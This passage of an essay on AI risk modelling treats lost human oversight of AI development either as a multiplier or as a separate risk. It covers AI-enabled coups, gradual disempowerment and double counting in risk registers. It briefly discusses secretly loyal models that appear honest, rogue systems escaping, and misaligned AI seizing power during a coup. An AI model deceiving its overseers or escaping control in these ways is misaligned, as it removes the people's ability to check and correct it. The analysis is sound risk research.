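Going from 100 people to ten raises the risk about a thousandfold. If the chance of an attempt had stayed at 1%, the risk would have risen only about a hundredfold. In the formula for total risk, attempts count toward the hazard rate h and objections toward the catch rate c, so losing staff raises h and lowers c.

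Colleagues don't decide independently. If all 100 are afraid of the leader, or agree with what the leader wants, the chance that nobody objects is far higher than 0.6%, so the table probably overstates the protection that a large staff provides. But a leader who needs only ten people can pick the most loyal ones. If each of them has a 1% chance of objecting, there is a 90% chance that nobody objects.

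In the September paper, Chan and colleagues extend the argument to governments. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. Automating important functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose support someone needs to take or consolidate power. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive military lead might also threaten or attack it first, even if nobody had yet tried to seize unchecked power.

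Tom Davidson co-wrote both the coups report and the September paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both rest mainly on reasoning about what future systems could do, because nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind.

### Whether a coup is just misuse

A coup is arguably a form of misuse, which risk lists already include. The removal test supports this, because if nobody were willing to misuse AI, nobody would attempt a coup, however few staff remained. We can also describe the hazard, a person who wants to seize power, without mentioning missing supervision. On the strict version of the test, coups therefore add nothing to s.

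The result is less clear if we remove only the hazards that exist at the start. Suppose nobody at an AI company wants to take over a country today. Ten years later, the company might need only five people and own systems that could outwit any government. Some of those five might be tempted to use them to take over, and people who want that kind of power would have a reason to seek the job. Having so few staff would then help create the hazard, much as a lack of supervision can let misalignment return.

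Those who want a separate entry also point out that making individual models behave well would not prevent a coup. A model that does whatever its operator asks is an ideal tool for a plotter, so a company could solve alignment in this sense while making a coup easier. Training models to refuse illegal orders, even from the people who run the company, is a possible defence. But those people control the training, and a secretly loyal model would appear to have the same scruples as an honest one, so someone else has to be able to check the models.

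One objection to the coup argument comes from a commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups*, who thinks an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems, because they could not easily use people to control those systems during the coup. Some human coups might therefore end as AI takeovers, so the two categories overlap. If the systems handed power back to the plotters, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

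Chan and colleagues accept that checks on power could survive if rivals also have powerful AI. They cite an estimate that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, which is a modest gap at today's pace. But by one of their estimates, full automation could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided that no other bottleneck appeared. A four-month lag would then equal about 40 months of progress at today's pace. The spread of AI therefore offers the least protection against coups during an intelligence explosion, which is when people worry about them most.

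### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires neither a plot nor a coordinated betrayal by AI systems. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The argument goes roughly like this:

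1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a degree of consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Organisations that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't, so the rest come under pressure to follow.
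4. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. People without economic power have less influence over laws, for example, and the laws can then weaken their economic position further.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a practical reason, apart from elections, to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If it came to rely on taxes from a few AI companies, and on machines for its police and civil service, it would lose little by neglecting its citizens. Such a state might still be very efficient, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lack ways for people to take part in governing it.

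Removing people from AI development could speed up research, so that substitutes for other workers arrive sooner and everyone has less time to respond. It may also affect what companies build. An engineer might object to a feature that makes lonely users dependent on a chatbot, while an AI agent instructed to increase usage may simply find the best way to do so. AI companies would also be among the first institutions to stop needing their staff, which would weaken one of the few groups that can influence these companies from inside.

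This danger does better on the removal test. It could arise even if nobody misused AI, no system had an accident, and every model did what its operator wanted. A ministry might ask for faster decisions and a manufacturer for lower costs, and both would get them. Thousands of reasonable requests like these could add up to a society in which people have no influence, though nobody asked for that. We can't describe this failure without mentioning that people were missing, so the risk belongs in s.

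However, most of the people no longer needed as a check on power would be workers, officials and voters, not supervisors of AI research. Institutions could drift away from human interests even if people carefully read every line of AI-written code. Only the extra risk from removing people from AI development belongs in s, the separate term for lost oversight. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that gradual disempowerment has a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe if people keep supervising AI development and a 5% chance if they don't. Then s would be the difference, two percentage points.

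Misalignment normally refers to AI systems, but in this scenario the systems do what their operators want. The term could be extended to a company or state that pursues goals the people in it did not intend, but that would not show anyone how to prevent the scenario. An alignment test on each model would find nothing wrong, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might never receive one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, therefore treats alignment as only the first phase of the problem. In the second, people have to keep effective control while AI becomes better than they are at almost everything, or find a way to give up control that still turns out well.

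### Small harms that add up

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that this definition leaves out a slower route. Smaller disruptions, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, could wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock pushes it into irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases do damage in a similar way, through many small emissions that add up. According to the Free Press Journal article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh considers a gradual breakdown like this the most probable of the common doomsday scenarios. He expects that planning rules, lawsuits and public anger would get in the way of a highly capable AI that tried to remake the planet. But he worries that job losses, misinformation, polarisation and artificial companionship could slowly pull society apart.

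Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, focuses on how such harms interact. He uses "polycrisis" for several distinct harms that together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. For example, mass unemployment might make people more receptive to disinformation, which might stop a government from responding to an engineered disease. If each of these would do one unit of damage alone but all three together would do ten, seven of the ten come from the interaction.

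The formula for total risk omits those seven units because it only adds up the separate effects of each hazard. They are not part of s either, because they come from interactions between unemployment, disinformation and disease, and would not exist without those harms. Loss of oversight could make the individual harms more common and leave fewer people who understand AI well enough to respond, so in this account it is mostly a multiplier.

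The result also depends on the categories in the risk list. Bales sorts risks into misuse, accidents and systemic harms. Systemic harms, such as lower wages, arise from the actions of many people without any one person or sudden event being responsible. Gradual disempowerment would also be a systemic harm, so a list with that category already covers it. If the list had only misuse, misalignment and accidents, it would have to go into s.

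Bales asks whether such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve attention, not whether it is likely. He also assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that people can still keep up with the pace of change, at least with the help of AI tools and faster institutions. A successful coup or an intelligence explosion could make those assumptions false, so his scenario is partly an alternative to the ones that worry Chan and colleagues.

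### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both treat people as bystanders and describe only feedback loops that make things worse. But people notice what a technology is doing to them and respond, and their response depends on how they interpret it as well as on its actual effects. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent opposition to AI has included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the American screenwriters' campaign for rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

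Laws and politics also differ between countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict both AI and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, and doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

These points make a smooth loss of human power less likely, but the historical examples are not very reassuring. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and gradual disempowerment removes that leverage. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold back a revolution. If that is right, resistance has to come while governments still need human soldiers and AI companies still need human researchers. Different national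 policies may not help much either if a few companies in the United States and China build the systems that everyone else uses.

Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the transition peaceful. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could form one political bloc, and people who have lost their work could form another. The two could come into serious conflict before AI is capable enough to replace most people, just because both expect that it soon will be. He calls such a break a "social singularity". A catastrophe that began this way would come from human conflict over AI.

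### Who would lose power

Davidson takes the coup risk seriously but doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), notes he describes as very rough, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He finds it hard to see how the presidents and chief executives at the top would lose power if alignment were solved. Their AI systems could truthfully warn them that they were heading for disaster. These leaders would be few enough to coordinate, and they would have every reason to.

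He makes a similar argument about the economy and culture. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn. People with money can then decide what kind of culture to pay for. Because the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can use AI to help them respond.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis reply that formal power is not the same as real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set them or decide how to spend them. AI systems that serve a ministry or a company might likewise leave the people in charge with nothing to do except sign documents. But English kings did not lose their power quietly, which weakens the comparison. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II fled when his opponents brought in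 a rival with an army. Culture is a harder problem for Davidson because it shapes what people want. If AI produces most of it, people may stop wanting the things that would have protected them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping people in charge puts a company at a serious competitive disadvantage. Of two evenly matched AI companies, one might let its agents make every decision while the other makes them wait until people have understood and approved each important step. If each wait slows the second company down, it falls behind and faces constant pressure to give up human review. Critics of the thesis answer that the second company could let its agents run everything from day to day and have them defer to people only on long-term aims and on how to use the profits. This would cause very little delay, but it would also mean giving up most of the oversight of AI development,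 because nobody would understand the process well enough to correct it. People would keep power under this arrangement only if the agents were reliably aligned, which is what supervision was supposed to establish.

Davidson also thinks replacing people with AI could sometimes be an improvement. Human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make fewer disastrous choices. If so, losing human oversight would remove some risks while adding others, and a fair estimate should subtract the risks removed from the risks added.

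Although he is sceptical of this risk, he accepts that all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved. His rough guess is that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson's objection also allows for a more plausible contribution to s. He finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing if it affects most people but spares the few who own capital and control AI. Those few would not need to plan a coup, because they could let competition reduce everyone else's influence. This risk would survive the removal test, since it could arise even if nobody misused an AI system and every model followed its instructions. It also would not require powerful people to lose control of their own companies or countries.

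Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on what the few did next. They might share the wealth, or they might establish a permanent dictatorship, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. This part of s can be estimated as the chance of such a concentration of power, times the chance that it ends in catastrophe, times the share of that risk due to the absence of people from AI development. Made-up values of 10%, 20% and 25% give 0.5%. Better alignment of individual models would not reduce this risk, because the scenario already assumes that they do what their operators want.

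## Adding up the probabilities without counting twice

An analyst who accepts that lost oversight makes a catastrophe more likely might give it its own line in a company's risk register (a list of dangers with a probability beside each). This could make the total more accurate or far too high, depending on what the other lines already include.

### How 3.5% becomes 6.3%

In the earlier example, total risk rises from 0.7% to 3.5% when the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. Using the lower catch rate, an analyst lists risks of 2.0% for misalignment, 1.0% for misuse and 0.5% for accidents. A colleague points out that oversight isn't on the list, although its decline added 2.8 percentage points of risk, so the analyst adds a line for "loss of oversight" at 2.8%. The list now adds up to 6.3%, but the risk is still 3.5%, because the first three lines already include those 2.8 points.

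The extra 2.8 points were already in the first three lines, as we can see by sorting the same scenarios in two ways at once:

| Hazard | Would happen even at a 90% catch rate | Happens only because the catch rate fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Misuse | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Accidents | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Total | 0.7% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Each scenario in the middle column of figures requires both a hazard that produces an error and weakened supervision that lets it through. The total is 3.5% whether the analyst adds the three hazards (2.0% + 1.0% + 0.5%) or the two columns (0.7% + 2.8%). Adding the 2.8% to the hazard total would count the middle column twice.

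The 2.8% figure for lost oversight is not wrong in itself. If the analyst had left the hazards at their old values of 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%, adding the new line would have brought the total to exactly 3.5%. But a reader who sees "misalignment: 2.0%" in a finished register can't tell what level of supervision the analyst assumed.

This mistake is especially easy to make when different people fill in different lines. An alignment team might estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe under today's monitoring, while a governance team estimates the risk added by changes in monitoring over the past two years. Both estimates can be sound, but adding them counts the effect of those changes twice.

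### Why the shares can add up to 180%

Restoring the catch rate to 90% would remove 2.8 of the 3.5 percentage points, or 80% of the risk. Eliminating misalignment would remove 57%, misuse 29% and accidents 14%. All four shares are correct, and they add up to 180% because they overlap, like the contributions in Ord's measure.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with sums like this. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. People who both smoke and drink get 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink. So smoking accounts for 75% of their cases and alcohol for 67%. These shares add up to 142% because some cases need both causes and are counted in both shares.

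*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) breaks a similar example down case by case. Of 1,000 people who smoke and have worked with asbestos, 35 get lung cancer. One would have got it anyway, nine get it because of smoking alone, four because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the combination. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the total of 35, because the 21 cases caused by the combination are counted twice.

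The 2.8 points in the AI example correspond to the 21 joint cases. The four cases that asbestos causes by itself correspond to the separate term s, the risk that exists only because oversight is missing. On the multiplier reading s is zero, so lost oversight can account for a very large share of the risk and still add nothing to a list that already covers the hazards properly.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the shares attributed to different causes can't add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland describe a paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Their objection would hold only if every case of cancer had a single cause. Someone could make the same mistake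 by arguing that misalignment, misuse and accidents already account for 100% of AI risk, leaving nothing for lost oversight to explain.

A share of 100% may also mean less than it seems to, because two causes can each have a share of 100%. Some strains of chicken develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who has only the susceptible strain and varies its feed will blame the diet. Yellow shanks require both the genes and the corn, so each accounts for every case. In the multiplier model, every catastrophe likewise requires both a hazard and a missed error, so all AI risk is due to inadequate supervision and all of it is also due to hazards.

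Analysts can get contributions that add up by removing the causes one after another, as *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* explains. Eliminating misalignment first removes 2.0 points, and restoring supervision's 90% catch rate removes 1.2 of the remaining 1.5. In the opposite order, restoring supervision removes 2.8 points and eliminating misalignment only 0.4. Both orders remove 3.2 points. Averaging them credits supervision with 2.0 points and misalignment with 1.2, which also add up to 3.2, but neither average is the reduction that change would achieve alone.

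Shares can also add up wrongly even when no scenario has two causes. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of a population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, 30% has another that triples it, and nobody has both. Calculated separately, the shares are 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% together, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases. Each calculation ignores the other exposure and so divides by too small a total number of cases. With the true total, the shares are about 11% and 33%, which add up to the correct 44%. Similarly, an alignment researcher's "60% of AI risk" and a biosecurity specialist's "50%" may be percentages of different totals.

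### Three ways to keep the total right

One solution is to leave oversight off the list of hazards and estimate every hazard at more than one level of oversight. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the catch rate stays at 90% and a 30% chance that it falls to 50%:

| Hazard | Risk at a 90% catch rate | Risk at a 50% catch rate | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.88% |
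| Misuse | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.44% |
| Accidents | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.22% |
| Total | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.54% |

The weighted risk for misalignment, for example, is (0.7 × 0.4%) + (0.3 × 2.0%) = 0.88%. Oversight affects every line but is not added as a separate line. This approach can also handle a hazard rate that rises when supervision is poor. If unnoticed flaws built up over several generations of models and doubled the hazard rate for misalignment, the misalignment risk at the lower catch rate would rise to 4.0% and the total in that column to 5.5%. The drawback is that the approach requires more estimates, including how likely oversight is to decline.

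An analyst can instead sort every scenario into exactly one class, using a rule that other people can check. Sorting by the hazard that started the chain of events gives 2.0% for misalignment, 1.0% for misuse and 0.5% for accidents. Filing a scenario under lost oversight whenever a 90% catch rate would have prevented it gives 2.8% for lost oversight and leaves 0.4% for misalignment, 0.2% for misuse and 0.1% for accidents. The total is 3.5% under both rules, but misalignment accounts for 57% of the risk under the first and 11% under the second, so anyone quoting these percentages should also state the rule.

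The rule also has to assign scenarios that fit two classes to one of them. If it classifies each scenario by what happened first, an employee training a hidden goal into a model counts as misuse, even though the model is then misaligned.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a division of this kind. They separate existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence:

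P(existential outcome) = P(outcome with such a catastrophe) + P(outcome without one)

The two parts can't overlap, because a catastrophe of the specified kind either happens or doesn't. As they point out, the causes may still interact. Competitive pressure could contribute to both parts, and their probabilities could still be added.

When classes are exclusive, readers may forget how much the rule leaves out. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares causes of ill health around the world, assigns each loss of health to a single immediate cause. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* objects that this creates an illusion of independence, as if removing a cause would reduce ill health by exactly the amount listed beside it. A register of AI risks sorted by initial hazard could mislead people in the same way, because it would assign no risk to lost oversight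 even though restoring oversight would remove 80% of the risk.

Giving each combination of causes its own class avoids counting the same risk twice. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to whole causal mechanisms instead of single exposures, so the weights sum to exactly 100%. In the AI example, 20% of the risk comes from errors that would get past even good supervision. The rest comes from weakened supervision combined with misalignment (46%), misuse (23%) or accidents (11%).

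The simplest solution is to estimate each hazard at the company's current catch rate and enter only s for lost oversight. If s is 0.5%, as in the earlier example of power passing to a few people without anyone plotting it, the total is 3.5% + 0.5% = 4.0%. Bringing people back and restoring the 90% catch rate would remove 3.3 percentage points, or about 83% of the risk, even though the entry for lost oversight is only 0.5%. If the multiplier reading is correct, that entry is zero.

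This works only if no other line already includes s. An entry for concentration of power or systemic harms may well cover it, and adding s would then cause double counting again, though on a smaller scale.

### How the total can come out too low

An analyst worried about double counting might delete the line for lost oversight without checking whether s is zero. In the last example, that would reduce the total from 4.0% to 3.5%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about their own formula, where an analyst may drop the part without a catastrophe only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero.

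Scenarios that belong in s are easy to leave out because they have never happened and may never involve a single dramatic event. *Dark Speculation* (2025) divides catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already occurred. Risk analysis that neglects speculative scenarios will be systematically biased. The paper proposes that permanent teams write detailed scenarios, that insurers and risk analysts estimate their probability and cost, and that each group learn from the other. A gradual loss of human influence would be hard for an insurer to assess, since it has no obvious date or size of claim, but a written scenario would at least let analysts include it in the calculation.

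*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reaches a similar conclusion about current models of AI risk. Many of these models may in effect provide lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can be good enough for comparing two precautions, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a system is safe, which requires knowing how bad things could be.

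Estimating each hazard as if supervision were intact causes a larger error, giving a total of 0.7% instead of 3.5%. Even careful experts can make this error. A specialist in biological weapons may assume that the company's monitors would notice a terrorist's requests, while an alignment researcher assumes that engineers read the code that agents write. If each specialist takes such safeguards for granted, none of their estimates will account for the decline in oversight.

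Multiplying averages can also hide risk. Suppose that AI research alternates between calm and hurried periods of equal length. In calm periods the hazard rate is 2% and supervisors miss 10% of dangerous errors. In hurried periods the hazard rate is 12% and they miss 50%. The averages are a hazard rate of 7% and a miss rate of 30%, which give a risk of 2.1%. The true figure is the average of the risks in the two kinds of period:

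(0.5 × 2% × 10%) + (0.5 × 12% × 50%) = 3.1%

The true risk is about 50% higher because the errors come when people are least able to catch them. A similar problem affects the catch rate when layers of review share a weakness, because an error that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the others.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which they think is rarely justified. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Including such connections is laborious because a model with five inputs has ten pairs, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to keep models small. For AI development, the connection between the hazard rate and the catch rate seems the most important to keep, since automation can worsen both at once.

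### What Ord's one in ten includes

The best-known figure for AI in a register of this kind is Ord's estimate, from 2020, of a one in ten chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* asks what this covers, since Ord doesn't define the term precisely and his table has no other entry for AI. The post lists five possibilities:

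- systems that don't try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that pursue what people think they value instead of what they truly value;
- systems that do their job but destabilise something else, such as nuclear deterrence.

Ord writes mainly about an AI system that seizes control of the future, and mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as other threats. Ord's one-in-ten estimate might therefore cover all five possibilities or only some of them. If it covers only some, Ord may consider the rest negligible, or the rest may be substantial but have no estimate.

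How to add lost oversight to Ord's table depends on which reading is correct. Suppose an analyst thinks that removing people from AI development adds two percentage points of risk by concentrating power. If the one in ten covers all risk from AI, it already includes those points, and the total for AI stays at 10%. If it covers only systems that turn against their operators, the total should be 12%. Ord also has a separate entry of one in 50 for "other" dangers of human origin, including dystopian scenarios. A permanent dictatorship established with AI could plausibly go under either entry, so an analyst could mistakenly count it in both.

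Double counting always pushes the total up, whereas ordinary uncertainty can push an estimate either way. Ord says his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and a single two-point overlap is small compared with a range from about 3% to 30%. But the error from double counting grows with every overlapping line.

It is also unclear what level of oversight the estimate assumes. Ord's total of one in six for all existential risks assumes that humanity takes serious steps to reduce them, and he thinks it would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual. He published these figures when people still did nearly all AI research, so they are now mostly of historical interest and are not suitable estimates for a company whose agents write most of its code.

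### Where Carlsmith's chain puts human correction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoided some of this ambiguity in a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, by breaking one kind of catastrophe into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the period runs to 2070:

1. Developers can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the strategic situation (65%).
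2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Human correction matters most at the fifth step, because people who notice the damage may still be able to stop it from growing. But oversight also affects earlier steps. Reviewers might catch a flaw during training, which would make it easier to build a safe system, and managers might refuse to deploy a system whose safety is in doubt.

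The effect of lost oversight therefore belongs in the probabilities of the individual steps. If weaker supervision raised the probability of the fourth step to 75% and the fifth to 60%, the product would rise from about 5% to 9%. Adding another four points for "loss of oversight" would count the same increase twice.

Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes in which AI systems do what their operators want. Neither a coup nor a gradual concentration of power using obedient systems would get past the fourth step. Someone using his method to estimate all AI risk would have to add risks such as misuse and accidents separately.

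The probabilities in a well-organised chain of steps can still be very uncertain. Reviewers who assigned probabilities to the same steps reached totals that differed by a factor of about a million, far more than the error from any double counting discussed here.

### A forum analysis that sums to 100%

A forum analysis from 2023, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to cover every kind of AI catastrophe without overlap. It started from a 26% chance of a global catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any valuable intellectual task as well as a professional, if developers built such a system by 2070. It then divided these catastrophes into those that involve loss of control and those that don't:

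| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Rounding explains the small differences in the sums. To avoid counting mixed cases twice, the analysis assigns each one to a single category. If a misaligned system spread confusion that led to a nuclear war, for example, the whole scenario would count as loss of control. The table supports the conclusion that other AI catastrophes deserve about as much attention as loss of control. Its figures are guesses from before AI systems did much AI research, but the method is still instructive.

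The first difficulty in adding lost oversight is knowing what the existing categories cover. The "other" column includes permanent totalitarianism and competitive pressures that overwhelm humanity's ability to steer the future, which are both among the best candidates for s. Many people would call the second a loss of control, and might add it to a table that already includes it.

The fixed total can also make some risks appear to fall when they haven't. The analysis first estimates the 26% total from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, then splits it into shares that must sum to 100%. Suppose supervision deteriorates and the risk from loss of control doubles from 9.1% to 18.2%, while nothing else changes. The total should rise to 35.1%. If an analyst updates only the split and keeps the total at 26%, the risk from other AI catastrophes appears to fall from 16.9% to 7.8%.

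The analysis acknowledges that a larger share for loss of control doesn't necessarily mean less risk of other kinds. It also treats intense competition as a condition that affects every later branch of its scenario tree, not as a separate catastrophe. It could have treated oversight the same way, with separate estimates for a world in which people check most AI research and one in which they don't.

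### Surveys with overlapping categories

The simplest way to prevent overlap in a survey is to ask about the outcome rather than its causes. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. These estimates include every cause the respondents considered, such as misalignment, misuse or accidents, and a catastrophe with three causes counts only once. But they can't be used to work out how much of the risk comes from each cause.

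*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the survey also asked several differently framed questions about extinction. Their answers can't be treated as parts of a total. One question asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%. Every such catastrophe would also count under the general question, yet the median answer there was 5%. Subtracting the narrower figure from the general one to find the risk from everything else would give minus 5%.

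Lists of individual estimates can also mix figures that cover different risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces several figures for the risk of extinction from losing control of AI, including more than 95% from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It also gives 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but that range includes intentional misuse. Adding a separate figure for misuse to Amodei's estimate would therefore count misuse twice, though this may not be true of the other estimates.

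The largest recent survey of separate AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has categories that clearly overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is much less severe than extinction.

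Those 18 figures add up to at least 180%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. If each were exactly 10% and the catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If the catastrophes overlapped as much as possible, the chance could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about this chance, because they did not ask about it and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures come from different groups of experts.

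The definitions explain much of the overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or failures in an AI system, so it includes all three hazards in the example. "Weapons and cyberattacks", at 21.0%, covers people using AI to do harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both categories. The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue whose entries often overlap, as Jackson and colleagues also note.

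Another of the five most severe risks, "competitive dynamics", is at least partly a multiplier. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its definition describes a race that makes companies and states more likely to release unsafe systems. The resulting catastrophe would often be counted under another risk as well, so adding up the percentages in a risk register would count some catastrophes more than once. People can still reasonably rank 24 overlapping concerns, and the survey's ranking may be more reliable than its percentages.

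A survey published in November 2026 instead required respondents to choose one primary cause, though the respondents were AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models the general question from the 2023 survey, and the median answer was 10%. Choosing a primary cause from the four categories of Hendrycks and colleagues, the models picked rogue AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

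These answers are weak evidence about the real risk. Kauk thinks they probably echo training data, including earlier surveys, and almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts. Multiplying 10% by 88% to report an 8.8% risk from rogue AI would also be a mistake, because the 88% is a share of answers, not a probability.

Still, the survey shows how assigning one cause to each catastrophe can hide the contribution of conditions such as poor oversight. Models had to select the most important of four causes, although the instructions stated that the causes can interact. Suppose a model predicted that a rogue system would escape because a hurried company had stopped checking its agents' work. The model would have to choose between rogue AI, competitive pressure and organisational failure. If its answer was rogue AI, the company's failure would not be counted, even if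 proper checks would have prevented the catastrophe.

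## What each view implies for interventions

A company that can fund one more precaution might try to make its models better behaved, catch more of their errors, or keep people in jobs that AI could do. The best choice depends on how large the hazards are, how good supervision already is, and whether the separate term s is zero.

### What each change is worth

In the running example, misalignment, misuse and accidents have hazard rates of 4%, 2% and 1%, supervision catches half of the dangerous errors, and the total risk is 3.5%. Halving the misalignment hazard lowers the sum of the hazard rates from 7% to 5% and the total risk to 2.5%, a reduction of 1.0 point. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% instead lowers the risk to 1.75%, a reduction of 1.75 points. Doing both lowers it to 1.25% (5% × 25%), a reduction of 2.25 points. This is half a point less than the sum of the separate reductions,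 2.75 points, because that sum counts twice the errors that either improvement alone would stop.

Each measure therefore makes the other less valuable. The same improvement in the catch rate would save only 0.75 points if misalignment had disappeared, and nothing if all three hazards had disappeared. If the hazards doubled, it would save 3.5 points. So if lost oversight is only a multiplier, a company should strengthen supervision as its models become more dangerous and can drop it once they are safe. But the company needs supervision to find out whether its models are safe, and whether later models still are.

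Now suppose that lost oversight is also a separate source of catastrophe, with s at 1%:

| Measure | Total risk if s is zero | Total risk if s is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Halve the misalignment hazard | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Raise the catch rate to 75% | 1.75% | 2.75% |
| Both | 1.25% | 2.25% |

Both measures reduce the risk by as much as before, but neither affects the extra 1%, whose share of the total rises from 22% to 44%. Even perfect alignment and detection would not bring the risk below 1%. To reduce it further, the company would have to change who takes part in AI development and what they can refuse.

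### Whether an AI monitor can replace a person

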